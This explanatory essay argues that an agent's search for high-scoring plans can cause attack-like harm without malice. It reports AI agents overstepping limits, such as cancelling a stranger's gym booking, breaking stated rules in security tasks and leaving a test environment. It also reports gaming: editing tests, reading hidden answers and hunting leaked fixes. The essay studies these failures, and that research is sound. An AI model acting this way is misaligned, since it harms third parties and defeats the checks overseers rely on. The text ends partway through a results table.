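# Can an AI agent's search cause attack-like failures without malice?

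## The claim and its four premises

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, usually through software tools, to complete a task. Many agents work by search. They generate several candidate actions or plans, either by reasoning about them or by trying them out, and keep those that score best. This search alone may be enough to cause an accident that looks like an attack although nobody planned one, because an agent that tries many plans can hit a rare flaw that ordinary use would almost never reach. This claim is less familiar than the concerns that discussions of risk tend to centre on, which are people misusing agents and agents pursuing the wrong goals.

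### A gym booking in Australia

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported what may be the country's first known autonomous cyber attack. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells the story. A man named Andrew was experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate other software. His copy ran on Anthropic's Claude, and Willison (2026) identified the version as Opus 4.6. Andrew asked the agent to book him into a popular fitness class. While doing so, the agent found that the booking system would accept reservations far beyond the gym's normal window. Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

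The agent replied that it had already cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, to test what the system allowed. The gym's API, the interface other programs use to send it commands, had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations", so the cancellation went through and Andrew moved up to third. He told the agent to put the person back, but it could not, because the API did stop users from making reservations or joining waitlists for someone else. The person would have to rejoin at the back of the queue, and apparently nobody told them.

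Andrew had asked for a class and for a better place in a queue, but not for experiments on a live system or for anyone's removal. The security researcher Florian Roth objected that this account understates Andrew's responsibility, because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue and Andrew asked for exactly that. The Next Web points out, however, that in the ABC's account the cancellation came before that request. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) puts the request first. The order affects how much blame Andrew carries, but he did not choose the method in either version. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, likewise called the removal an unintended way of achieving the task, which the user had not explicitly approved (ASD 2026). The evidence is fairly thin, resting largely on Andrew's account and the agent's messages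 to him. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and the booking software's maker would not discuss specific security matters.

The booking case illustrates the terms used here. The agent is OpenClaw with Claude inside it, and its search consisted of trying commands to see which ones went through. The score is whatever signal the agent or its training uses to prefer one plan over another. Nobody wrote a score down in this case, but Andrew's place in the queue is a reasonable guess, and the agent reported its result in those terms. The base policy is the agent's behaviour before any selection among candidates, and it is the baseline for judging how rare a failure is. Here, the base rate is how often a stranger would lose a place if someone asked the same model a million times for its first idea about a waitlist and ran each idea without comparing it with others. No published figure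 exists for this agent. The failure region is the set of action sequences that cause a specified harm, in this case every sequence in which the agent cancels somebody else's booking.

### Accidents, attackers and two kinds of guarantee

Writers on AI risk usually sort harms by who, if anyone, intended them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary; misalignment, where the AI system is the adversary; and mistakes, where the system causes harm without realizing it and there is no adversary. A fourth group, structural risks, covers harms that arise among many parties with no single one at fault. The groups are separated because different causes call for different defences. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws a similar line between unintentional failures and intentional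 attacks, each with its own methods.

Safety and security use separate methods for a statistical reason. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents are fairly stable over time, so engineers with enough data can estimate how often each kind of fault occurs and reduce the total. This gives them an average-case guarantee, which bounds how often failure occurs when situations and actions come from a stated distribution. Attackers do not draw their actions from that distribution. A route that an accident triggers one time in a million may be one that an attacker takes every time. Engineers who expect attackers therefore want a worst-case guarantee that failure does not occur for any input or action in a stated set. If L(x) is the loss that input x causes, safety work typically minimizes the average of L(x) over a distribution,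 and security work minimizes the maximum of L(x) over a set, which a single rare fault can determine even though it barely changes the average.

Suppose, for illustration, that stray commands cancel the wrong person's booking once in a million requests, and that the gym's system handles 1,000 requests a day. A wrong cancellation then happens about once every three years, and a sensible manager might well leave the bug alone. But someone who wants to clear the waitlist can exploit the bug to do it this afternoon. It is not obvious which of these timescales applies to an agent whose only task is to get its user into a class.

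Shah and colleagues would expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to handle mistakes. They think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, partly because defences that hold against adversaries should also hold against blunders. That is fair where such defences exist, but the gym had none on the command that mattered. They also argue that mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so more capable systems will make fewer of them. A more capable agent does make fewer slips, but its search may also find more actions that no safeguard blocks.

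The booking does not fit neatly into any of the three groups. Andrew did not misuse the agent in the sense of wanting the harm. "Mistake" also fits poorly, because the agent said in its own message that the reservation was another person's. Misalignment comes closest, since Shah and colleagues define it broadly enough to cover specification gaming, meeting the literal objective without doing what the designers intended. But that would make the agent the "adversary", even though it told its user what it had done and, when asked, drafted an email to warn the software company about the flaw.

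### The argument

The claim that a search can produce attack-like accidents rests on four premises:

1. *Existence*: rare routes to harm exist in the agent's surroundings, even if its base policy would almost never take one.
2. *Payoff*: some of those routes score well.
3. *Reach*: the search can find them with the time and attempts it has.
4. *No rejection*: neither the agent nor its surroundings rule them out once the search has found them.

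If all four premises hold, the chance of harm depends on which outcomes the search can reach, not on how often ordinary behaviour reaches them, so tests that sample ordinary behaviour measure the wrong quantity. None of the premises requires a hostile goal or a malicious user.

Existence is the easiest premise to grant. The gym's flaw was an ordinary one. According to The Next Web, a developer had considered who may take a place but not who may lose one. Large software systems contain many such gaps, and most go unused for years.

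Payoff is comparative, because a harmful route has to beat the harmless ones that the search has also found. Roth's objection helps show when it will. If the gym offered no legitimate way up the list, every honest plan left Andrew in fourth place, so any plan that removed someone ahead of him did better. If there had been a free place in another class at the same hour, the harmful route would have had to compete with a harmless one.

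The search at the gym had a short reach, involving one command and one stranger's identifier. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes from many other settings. Simulated agents used bugs in a physics engine to "surf" on boxes, and others exploited blind spots in a learned model of their world, scripted opponents in games, or the people there to help them. The paper concludes that optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a search concentrates on high-scoring plans compared with the base policy, is not confined to a task's nominal boundaries. Anecdotes can establish that this happens in many kinds of system. They are weak evidence of how often it happens, because uneventful searches don't produce anecdotes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found a similar pattern in recent incidents, in which people set the objective and agents that met a barrier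 kept looking for another way through. These incidents ranged from the gym booking to the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The fourth premise is the most open to doubt, and it is the one people can do the most about. The gym's API already refused two of the three commands, and a check on the third would have prevented the failure. The agent could also have rejected the idea, as a human assistant would be expected to. Graham Barlow of TechRadar now adds a line to every prompt telling the agent to use only the options available to an ordinary user and to ask before taking any irreversible action.

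Such a safeguard has to act early enough to prevent harm. When an agent compares plans by reasoning alone, a person or a filter can inspect the chosen plan before it runs. The gym agent instead searched by trying actions on a live system. It described the cancellation as a test, so the harm occurred while it was still finding out what was possible. Reviewing only finished plans would not have prevented that harm.

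### From the security mindset to AI

The argument grew out of a habit of thought in computer security. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalled opening a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address was on the card. He also described SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. His first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. People with the security mindset ask how someone could make a thing fail, rather than how it can work as engineers ordinarily do, whether or not they mean to exploit the answer.

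Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the idea to AI in *AI safety mindset*, a page on the online reference work Arbital that was last updated in 2017. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, because an AI is not an adversary if everything goes right, but it resembles one in that it optimizes. Predicting that an optimizer will do the sensible thing means claiming that no other available option scores higher, including options nobody has thought of. His example is a suggestion by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber that a drive to compress sensory data better would lead an AI to science and art. Both do help with compression, but the AI would score far higher by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key, since data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

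Yudkowsky also says that ordinary engineering and security differ in logical form. A bridge builder needs one design that stands, while a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack within the opponent's power. Surviving the attacks so far is only probabilistic evidence that the design will survive the next one. This is the same worst-case guarantee, now required of a system that has no outside attacker.

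One comment on Arbital's *AI safety mindset* objects that the page relies on two different assumptions. The commenter finds it intuitive and pretty defensible that "your maximizers might maximize really well", but considerably more speculative that any impressive use of machine learning may produce a malicious superintelligence. The four premises need only the first assumption. Another objection in the discussion is that advice to adopt the security mindset usually implies that preventing attacks justifies the extra work, which the analogy with cryptography does not establish for AI. An argument from search does not establish it either until someone estimates how far real searches reach.

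### A weak and a strong reading

That estimate matters because "the search can find them" has two meanings. On the weak reading, search can make an action fairly likely even if the base policy would take it only once in a million tries. On the strong reading, search finds the worst case, so the agent will reach a harmful route if one exists anywhere in the set of possible actions. The gym story matched a hypothetical from Schneier's talks, and in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) he came close to the strong reading, concluding that if anything has a vulnerability, AIs are going to find and exploit it.

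The two readings require different guarantees. If the strong reading is right, only a worst-case guarantee is adequate, because a single open route is enough to cause a failure. If only the weak reading is right, a guarantee computed on ordinary behaviour still fails, but one that accounts for the strength of the search might hold.

The strong reading also assumes that the highest-scoring action is the most harmful one, which the four premises do not establish. Without that assumption, an agent searching for the highest score would not choose the same action as an attacker trying to do the most damage. The gym booking supports at most the weak reading. A saboteur using the same flaw could have emptied the class, and even an agent concerned only with Andrew's position could have cancelled the reservations of all three people ahead of him to put him first. This agent cancelled one reservation,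 moved him up one place and told him.

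## How selection changes the probability of a rare failure

A simple model of search makes the weak reading exact. An agent draws n plans independently from its base policy, scores them all and runs the one with the highest score. Machine-learning researchers call this best-of-n sampling. A fraction p of the base policy's plans lie in the failure region, so an agent that ran the first plan it drew would fail with probability p. When the agent chooses among n plans, its probability of failure depends on how the failing plans score relative to the others.

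### Where the failures rank

Suppose that every failing plan outscores every harmless one. An agent that compares n plans and runs the highest-scoring one then fails whenever at least one of them is a failing plan. If each plan independently has probability p of being a failing one, all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so the agent fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, the probability is about 1% for an agent that compares 10,000 plans and about 63% for one that compares a million.

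If a plan's score is unrelated to whether it fails, the top-scoring plan is as likely to fail as one picked at random, so the probability of failure stays at p however long the agent searches. If failing plans score lowest, the agent runs one only when all n plans it has drawn are failing ones, which happens with probability p^n. In that case, comparing two plans cuts a one-in-a-million risk to one in a trillion.

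Search raises the risk only of failures that help achieve the agent's goal. It filters out plans that crash the agent's own program and finds plans that move its user up a waitlist, even if both kinds are equally rare to begin with.

Most real rankings place some harmless plans above the failures and some below. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula that covers these rankings. The agent ends up with a given plan with probability F^n − F₋^n, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that plan and F₋ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. If a share q of plans are harmless and beat every failing plan, and the failing plans, a share p, come next in the ranking, the chance of failure is (1 − q)^n − (1 − q − p)^n.

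With p at one in a million and q at one in a thousand, this chance peaks at about one in 2,700 when the agent compares 1,000 plans. By 10,000 plans it has dropped to less than half of p, because the agent has almost certainly found a harmless plan that scores better. A longer search therefore reduces the risk once it is likely to turn up such a plan. If these plans are very rare, the risk keeps rising for longer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) works this out for prompts that a language model seldom answers acceptably. For a fixed number of good candidates, drawing more bad ones can only raise the chance that a bad one scores highest.

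### A bound that holds for any score

An agent of this kind can run only a plan that it has drawn. If each of n plans has probability p of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, np. This bound holds however the agent scores the plans, even if the draws aren't independent. The failure rate with selection is therefore at most n times the rate engineers measure without it. If a failure occurs once in a million plans, an agent that compares 100 plans per task will have that failure at most once in 10,000 tasks.

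Measuring p is difficult. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2016) describes a "rule of 59" for random search: the best of 59 samples falls in the top 5% with probability of at least 0.95, since 1 − 0.95^59 is just over 0.95. By the same arithmetic, 59 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that p is below 5%. An engineer who wants to limit the risk to 1% for an agent that compares 10,000 plans needs p to be below one in a million. Showing that at the same confidence level takes about three million tests without a failure.

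Nishihara and colleagues add that the guarantee is relative to the distribution that supplies the samples and does not describe that distribution. The same limit applies to np, because p depends on the model, its instructions and its tools. A new prompt could change p by a larger factor than any plausible n.

### Why a small divergence can hide a large change

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a search has moved an agent from its base policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a plan's new probability and its old one, averaged over the plans that the agent now runs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n, the literature had long given the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every plan is very unlikely, but can be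 far too high otherwise. For a fair coin where heads scores higher than tails, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

At n = 10,000, the bound on the divergence is about 8.2 nats. If failing plans score highest, the failure rate may have risen nearly 10,000-fold, from one in a million to 1%. Such a large increase fits within the bound because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the increase, weighted by how often the failure now occurs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an approximation. If a policy copies the base policy except that a fraction α of the time it takes an action whose base probability is q, the divergence is about α log(α/q). Here α is 1% and q is one in a million, so the logarithm is about 9.2 and the divergence is less than a tenth of a nat.

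Divergence also sets only a loose limit on how often a rare failure can occur. A policy 8.2 nats from the base policy could in principle produce a one-in-a-million failure about 64% of the time, whereas np limits best-of-10,000, which has about the same divergence, to 1%. When the agent's search method is known, np is the better limit to use. Some training methods use a divergence penalty to keep a model close to its base policy, but this controls the average change and may barely limit how much more likely a rare action becomes.

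### Feedback between attempts

The np bound assumes that every plan comes from the base policy. An agent that learns from one attempt before making the next violates this assumption, so its probability of failure can be much higher than np.

Suppose an exploit has six steps and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each step correctly. A blind guess at the whole sequence succeeds one time in a million, so the agent needs about a million tries on average. But if it can recognise each correct step, perhaps because an error message changes or a file opens, it can keep what worked and guess only at the next step. Each step then takes ten tries on average, and the whole exploit takes about 60. The agent has a 56% chance of finishing within 60 tries, compared with 0.006% if it guesses the whole sequence blindly each time.

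The estimate was wrong because p applied to complete plans drawn from scratch, while the agent was extending a partial one. The relevant probability is that of each step given the steps before it. Testers who start every run from the beginning would almost never see this exploit, but they might see it if they started some runs from partway through. How much a system reveals when it refuses a command also matters. If the system returns the same refusal until all six steps are right, the agent is back to a million tries.

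Stepwise selection helps language models too, though less. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a method that picks the best continuation after each block of text instead of choosing among full answers. It generally reaches a similar balance of reward and divergence with an n about ten times smaller.

### Trying plans in the world

The formulas for the three rankings describe search in thought, where the agent compares many plans and runs one. An agent that searches by trial runs them all. Its score decides which result it keeps, but by then every attempt has had its effects. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n whatever the score. With p at one in a million, the difference looks like this:

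| How failing plans score | In thought, 10,000 plans | In thought, 1,000,000 plans | In the world, 10,000 tries | In the world, 1,000,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1% | 63% | 1% | 63% |
| No relation to failure | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1% | 63% |
| Lowest | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1% | 63% |

The argument therefore doesn't need the payoff premise when an agent tries out actions in the real world. The gym agent's test cancellation was such a trial. Agents also tend to get real feedback by running things, so those best placed to build a long exploit step by step are often the ones whose failed attempts do damage. A test copy of the system prevents this damage as long as the attempts stay inside the copy.

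### Four ways a score can mislead

So far this section has taken the ranking as given. In practice, people choose a score because it usually tracks what they want, and the risk comes from plans where the score doesn't match what they want. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

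Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and the hardest to avoid. If a score equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for a high score also selects for noise, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests, though still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit works in ordinary weather but is misleading when used to find the windiest site.

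Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the score does not change the goal, because the two were correlated for some other reason. For example, a teacher who alters test marks does not improve what students have learned. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a second agent with a different goal exploits the score that the first agent uses. The standard example is the bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed the snakes.

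A rare, high-scoring failure is most naturally classed as extremal. Demski and Garrabrant find this type especially worrying because weak optimization may not reveal it. They suggest that the four types tend to appear in a rough order as optimization grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial.

They also argue that the adversarial type needs no outside opponent, because a large and rich enough space of plans is bound to contain some that work as adversarial strategies, and a strong enough search may select one. This is close to the claim examined here, but it is an argument about what the space contains and leaves open how much search it takes to find such a plan. Experiments from a few years ago do not settle that question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how language models degrade as they optimize a learned score. It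 was not expected to capture adversarial effects because its models were too weak to produce them, and it cautioned against extrapolating to models that could.

Selection can improve an agent's average output at first and then make a rare failure common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6 and scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its score to 0.64. Across ordinary outputs, the correlation between score and acceptability is about 0.88. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n draws. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, because the worse of the two common outputs is selected less often. By 100 draws it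 has fallen to 0.47, because the rare output usually appears at least once and is selected whenever it does. Someone who tested the score with only four draws would have missed this decline and had good reason to recommend more draws.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether more selection helps or harms depends largely on how often the score is extremely wrong. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls slowly as the values get more extreme. A power law has a heavy tail, so one enormous value is much less surprising than it would be under a normal distribution, which has a light tail.

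El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They keep only the options in the top fraction α by score and ask what happens to the goal as α shrinks. A larger n in best-of-n corresponds roughly to a smaller α. When the error is independent of the goal, they prove quite different outcomes for different tails:

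- With a bounded goal and an exponential error, the goal improves and then reaches a plateau. Further selection is useless but does no harm.
- With a normal goal and a normal error, the correlation between score and goal among the surviving options fades to zero, but extremely slowly.
- With a bounded goal and a power-law error, the correlation among the survivors turns negative. The expected goal rises at first, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection at all.
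- With power laws for both, the heavier tail wins. If the goal has it, the correlation approaches 1 and more selection stays beneficial. If the error's tail is heavier, strong selection does harm.

A high correlation between score and goal is therefore a poor guide to how much search is safe. Suppose the correlation is 0.99. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule that a search should keep at least the top 14% of options. Best-of-ten already breaks this rule, since it keeps only the top 10%. For normal errors with the same correlation, their formula lets a search keep as few as about one option in 50 billion before the link between score and goal is in doubt. Some heavy-tailed cases also tolerate much more search than the rough rule suggests. In one of their examples with two power laws, harm sets in only when the search keeps fewer than about one option in four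 million.

Kwa and colleagues find a similar split when they condition on a score above some threshold and raise the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and light-tailed enough, and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value falls back to the base policy's average, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

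That name is a little too strong for rare failures. When an independent error outweighs the goal in the score, selection becomes random with respect to the goal. The ranking is then unrelated to failure, so the failure rate returns to p. The rate can rise well above p only if the score is most wrong about the plans that do harm, which the independence assumption rules out.

The results get worse when the error is not independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. As selection for a high score gets stronger, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. They also simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Score and goal have a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate settings, yet the setting with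 the highest score achieves a true value of 986, while the best setting achieves about 56,500. They call such a toy model suggestive rather than compelling evidence.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence between goal and error more systematically. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal grows without limit as selection strengthens, whatever their correlation. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's power law has a thinner tail, so heavier tails are not always worse when goal and error are dependent.

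*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers rewards whose tails fall off like exp(−x^θ), a broad class between normal distributions and power laws. For these rewards, best-of-n can raise the reward only by an amount on the order of (log n)^(1/θ), which grows slowly enough to avoid severe catastrophic Goodhart. Some learned scores look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were approximately normal. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though they doubt that the errors are independent of the true value.

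The most direct test examines the scores of right and wrong answers separately. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) model best-of-n as succeeding when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the top answer tends to come from the group with the higher average score, but with many it tends to come from the group with the heavier upper tail. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, and correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy rises with n and then collapses. The decline begins at roughly n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers.

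This turning point depends heavily on the spreads. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the turn comes near 3,000 samples, and if they have one of 1.5, it comes at about seven. If the correct answers have the larger spread, or an equal spread and a higher mean, accuracy climbs towards 100% as n grows, though more slowly than with a perfect judge and sometimes after an initial dip. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail in the scores as a whole is no problem if the correct answers supply it. For a rare failure, np still matters too, so failing plans cannot dominate until n is on the order of 1/p, however widely their scores are spread.

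A test of the theory used 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each pair and six reward models. The problems came from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Correct answers generally had the higher mean score, and wrong answers often had the larger variance, a combination that makes heavy search reduce accuracy. On some problems accuracy rose and then fell as search increased, while on others it kept improving.

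How far these results reach is disputed. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the error is the gap between the score and a true goal that nobody can write down. They regard the harmful regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a principled limit on optimization. The theorems do not establish that default, since they cover particular families of distributions and several of those give good outcomes. Where a computer can check the answers, researchers can also measure both tails. But measurements on this scale will usually miss very rare failures, because 10,000 responses to a problem have only about a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million failure.

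## Why harmful or unintended routes can score well

Search makes a rare failure common only if the failure scores well. Hardly anyone designs a score to reward damage, but a damaging plan can still outscore a legitimate one, usually because the score leaves something out. Researchers had collected many examples of this before language models could operate other software.

### Gaming, hacks and clever solutions

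Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm collected the reward by flipping the block over.

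In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), Schneier defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms "at the expense of some other part of that system". A second, broader definition covers anything a system allows that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. The hacker follows the rules while defeating their purpose, so hacking in this sense is not cheating. Schneier's examples include companies using Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to tax havens.

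Under the two definitions, gaming goes against the intentions of whoever set the objective, while a hack goes against those of whoever designed the system. A robot arm that flips a block disappoints its designers but takes nothing from anyone else. An agent that moves its user up a waitlist by removing a stranger may deliver exactly what its user wanted. A score that better captured the user's wishes would not prevent that harm, because it would still leave out the stranger's interests.

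An ordinary mistake is different because it fails the literal objective too. If an agent books Tuesday's class when its user asked for Thursday's, a search that compares several plans will tend to discard that one. A bug that an agent triggers need not be an exploit either. Schneier describes a typo in a 2017 US tax law that classed military death benefits as earned income, which left bereaved families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody could use the typo to pay less tax, so it was a bug but not a vulnerability. The payoff premise depends on whether triggering a bug raises the score. A search can keep a plan because it worked, even if nothing in the agent represents why it worked.

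Clever solutions are the hardest to separate from gaming. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which surprised experts. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped block on a single spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. The same kind of optimization finds both, and which one it finds depends on whether the specification was right. Schneier also calls his own definition subjective, but his clause about expense helps distinguish the two, because Move 37 came only at the expense of an opponent who had agreed to play.

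### Where the extra score comes from

An unintended route can outscore the intended one for at least four reasons. The most familiar is that the score measures a proxy for the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that points would reflect progress in the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% higher than human players on average.

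Theory suggests that few proxies are inherently safe to optimize. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, two different reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. In all other cases, some change in policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, but the result does not show that a realistic search would find it. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for finite sets of policies.

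A second reason is that nobody stated the constraint that the route violates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by copying, varying and selecting them. In one experiment, programs scored well if their output was close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once. One program had deleted the target files, which resulted in full marks for it and all its peers. No one had written a rule against deleting the answers, presumably because no human programmer would have needed it. Schneier gives the similar example of a request for coffee, where a person would know not to snatch a cup from whoever is standing nearest. Designers can add such rules once they have seen a violation, but they can't list them all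 in advance.

Sometimes the intended route is blocked and only an unintended one reaches the goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security tasks of this kind. In one, the agent has an ordinary user's login to a helpdesk and must check whether that account can retrieve a code from a restricted ticket. It is told to avoid changing who owns a ticket. Direct requests for the ticket fail, but an internal command lets the user take ownership of it and read the code. The honest finding is that normal access does not reveal the code, but an agent that reports this has no code to hand in.

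Across eight models, agents broke the stated limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Caldwell and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on how often the agents would break the limits if a permitted route to the same goal existed. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes persistence as the precursor, because an agent that keeps optimizing after exhausting the legitimate route can end up searching for a loophole.

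The last reason is that some resources, such as credentials, help with almost any task. In Schneier's account of the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, the attackers entered through a flaw in a consumer complaint site, found usernames and passwords that opened other parts of the network, and eventually took personal information about 147 million people. An agent that needs only one file could benefit from the same passwords. Control of the grader is even more widely useful, because it could raise an agent's score on any task the grader scores. In an early version of *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test for agents that repair faults, one agent gained the ability to run its own commands on the machine that graded it.

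*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) states that an agent's effective task includes every available action that can raise its score. The written instructions may describe only a small part of that task.

### How training reinforces a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If the reward depends only on passing a test, a trick that passes gets the same credit as a real solution.

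*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread in this kind of training. The prediction depends on how common a behaviour is at the start and how large its reward advantage is. In an invented example where each update multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 1.1, the shortcut grows from one attempt in a thousand to half of all attempts in just over 70 updates. A shortcut can take much longer to first appear. If the model makes 1,000 attempts per update, a one-in-a-million shortcut takes about 1,000 updates on average to appear, and until then training has nothing to reinforce.

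Harmful behavior can spread during training without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple simulated policy with a trait that was not part of the reward function. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with reward and less common when the correlation was negative. If no attempt showed the trait, its frequency could not change.

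In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a small arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. Training rewarded the model for passing the test, while the researchers separately checked the arithmetic. Only two of eight models learned to exploit the loophole from reinforcement learning alone. One of them changed the target to match a sum it could already do.

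The researchers then gave the models about 15,600 worked examples before reinforcement learning. A stronger model had written the examples and had cheated in about 1.2% of them. Some models that had resisted the loophole now exploited it more than 96% of the time, though Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. To learn a high-scoring shortcut, a model therefore has to try it occasionally. Over 325 training runs on coding tasks, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that a model that cheated more at the start could still take longer to reach the point where half its attempts were cheats. The order of the tasks and the number of attempts at each one also affected how fast the shortcut took over.

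A habit learned this way may outlast the conditions that rewarded it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine current models 20 hard programming tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux. These projects use git, which stores past versions of the code, and a carelessly built training environment can include the later version that contains the fix. Gui removed all later versions and blocked the network. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, first in the project's history, then in git's internal storage and finally across the whole disk. No model did this on two of the easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had only one flagged action, inspecting installed packages while fixing a build problem, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

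These searches could not have succeeded because there was no answer to find. Gui infers that the models had learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, but Gui did not observe the training, and some of the flagged actions, such as listing installed libraries, can be innocent. If the inference is right, an agent may try a harmful route that does not score well in its current system because similar routes scored well in training.

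### An experiment with planted exploits

Researchers usually detect gaming by reading transcripts and judging what the agent was doing. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead planted exploits and used software to record each use. The agent played text games from an existing collection, with a mock file system alongside each game. The researchers told the agent to follow the game's rules but did not specify how it could use the files.

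The main comparison covered 12 models and 21 games, with five runs of three consecutive games for each model-game pair. The rates below are the share of runs in which the agent used a planted exploit at least once.

| Planted exploit | What the agent does | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reads a file containing the answer | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
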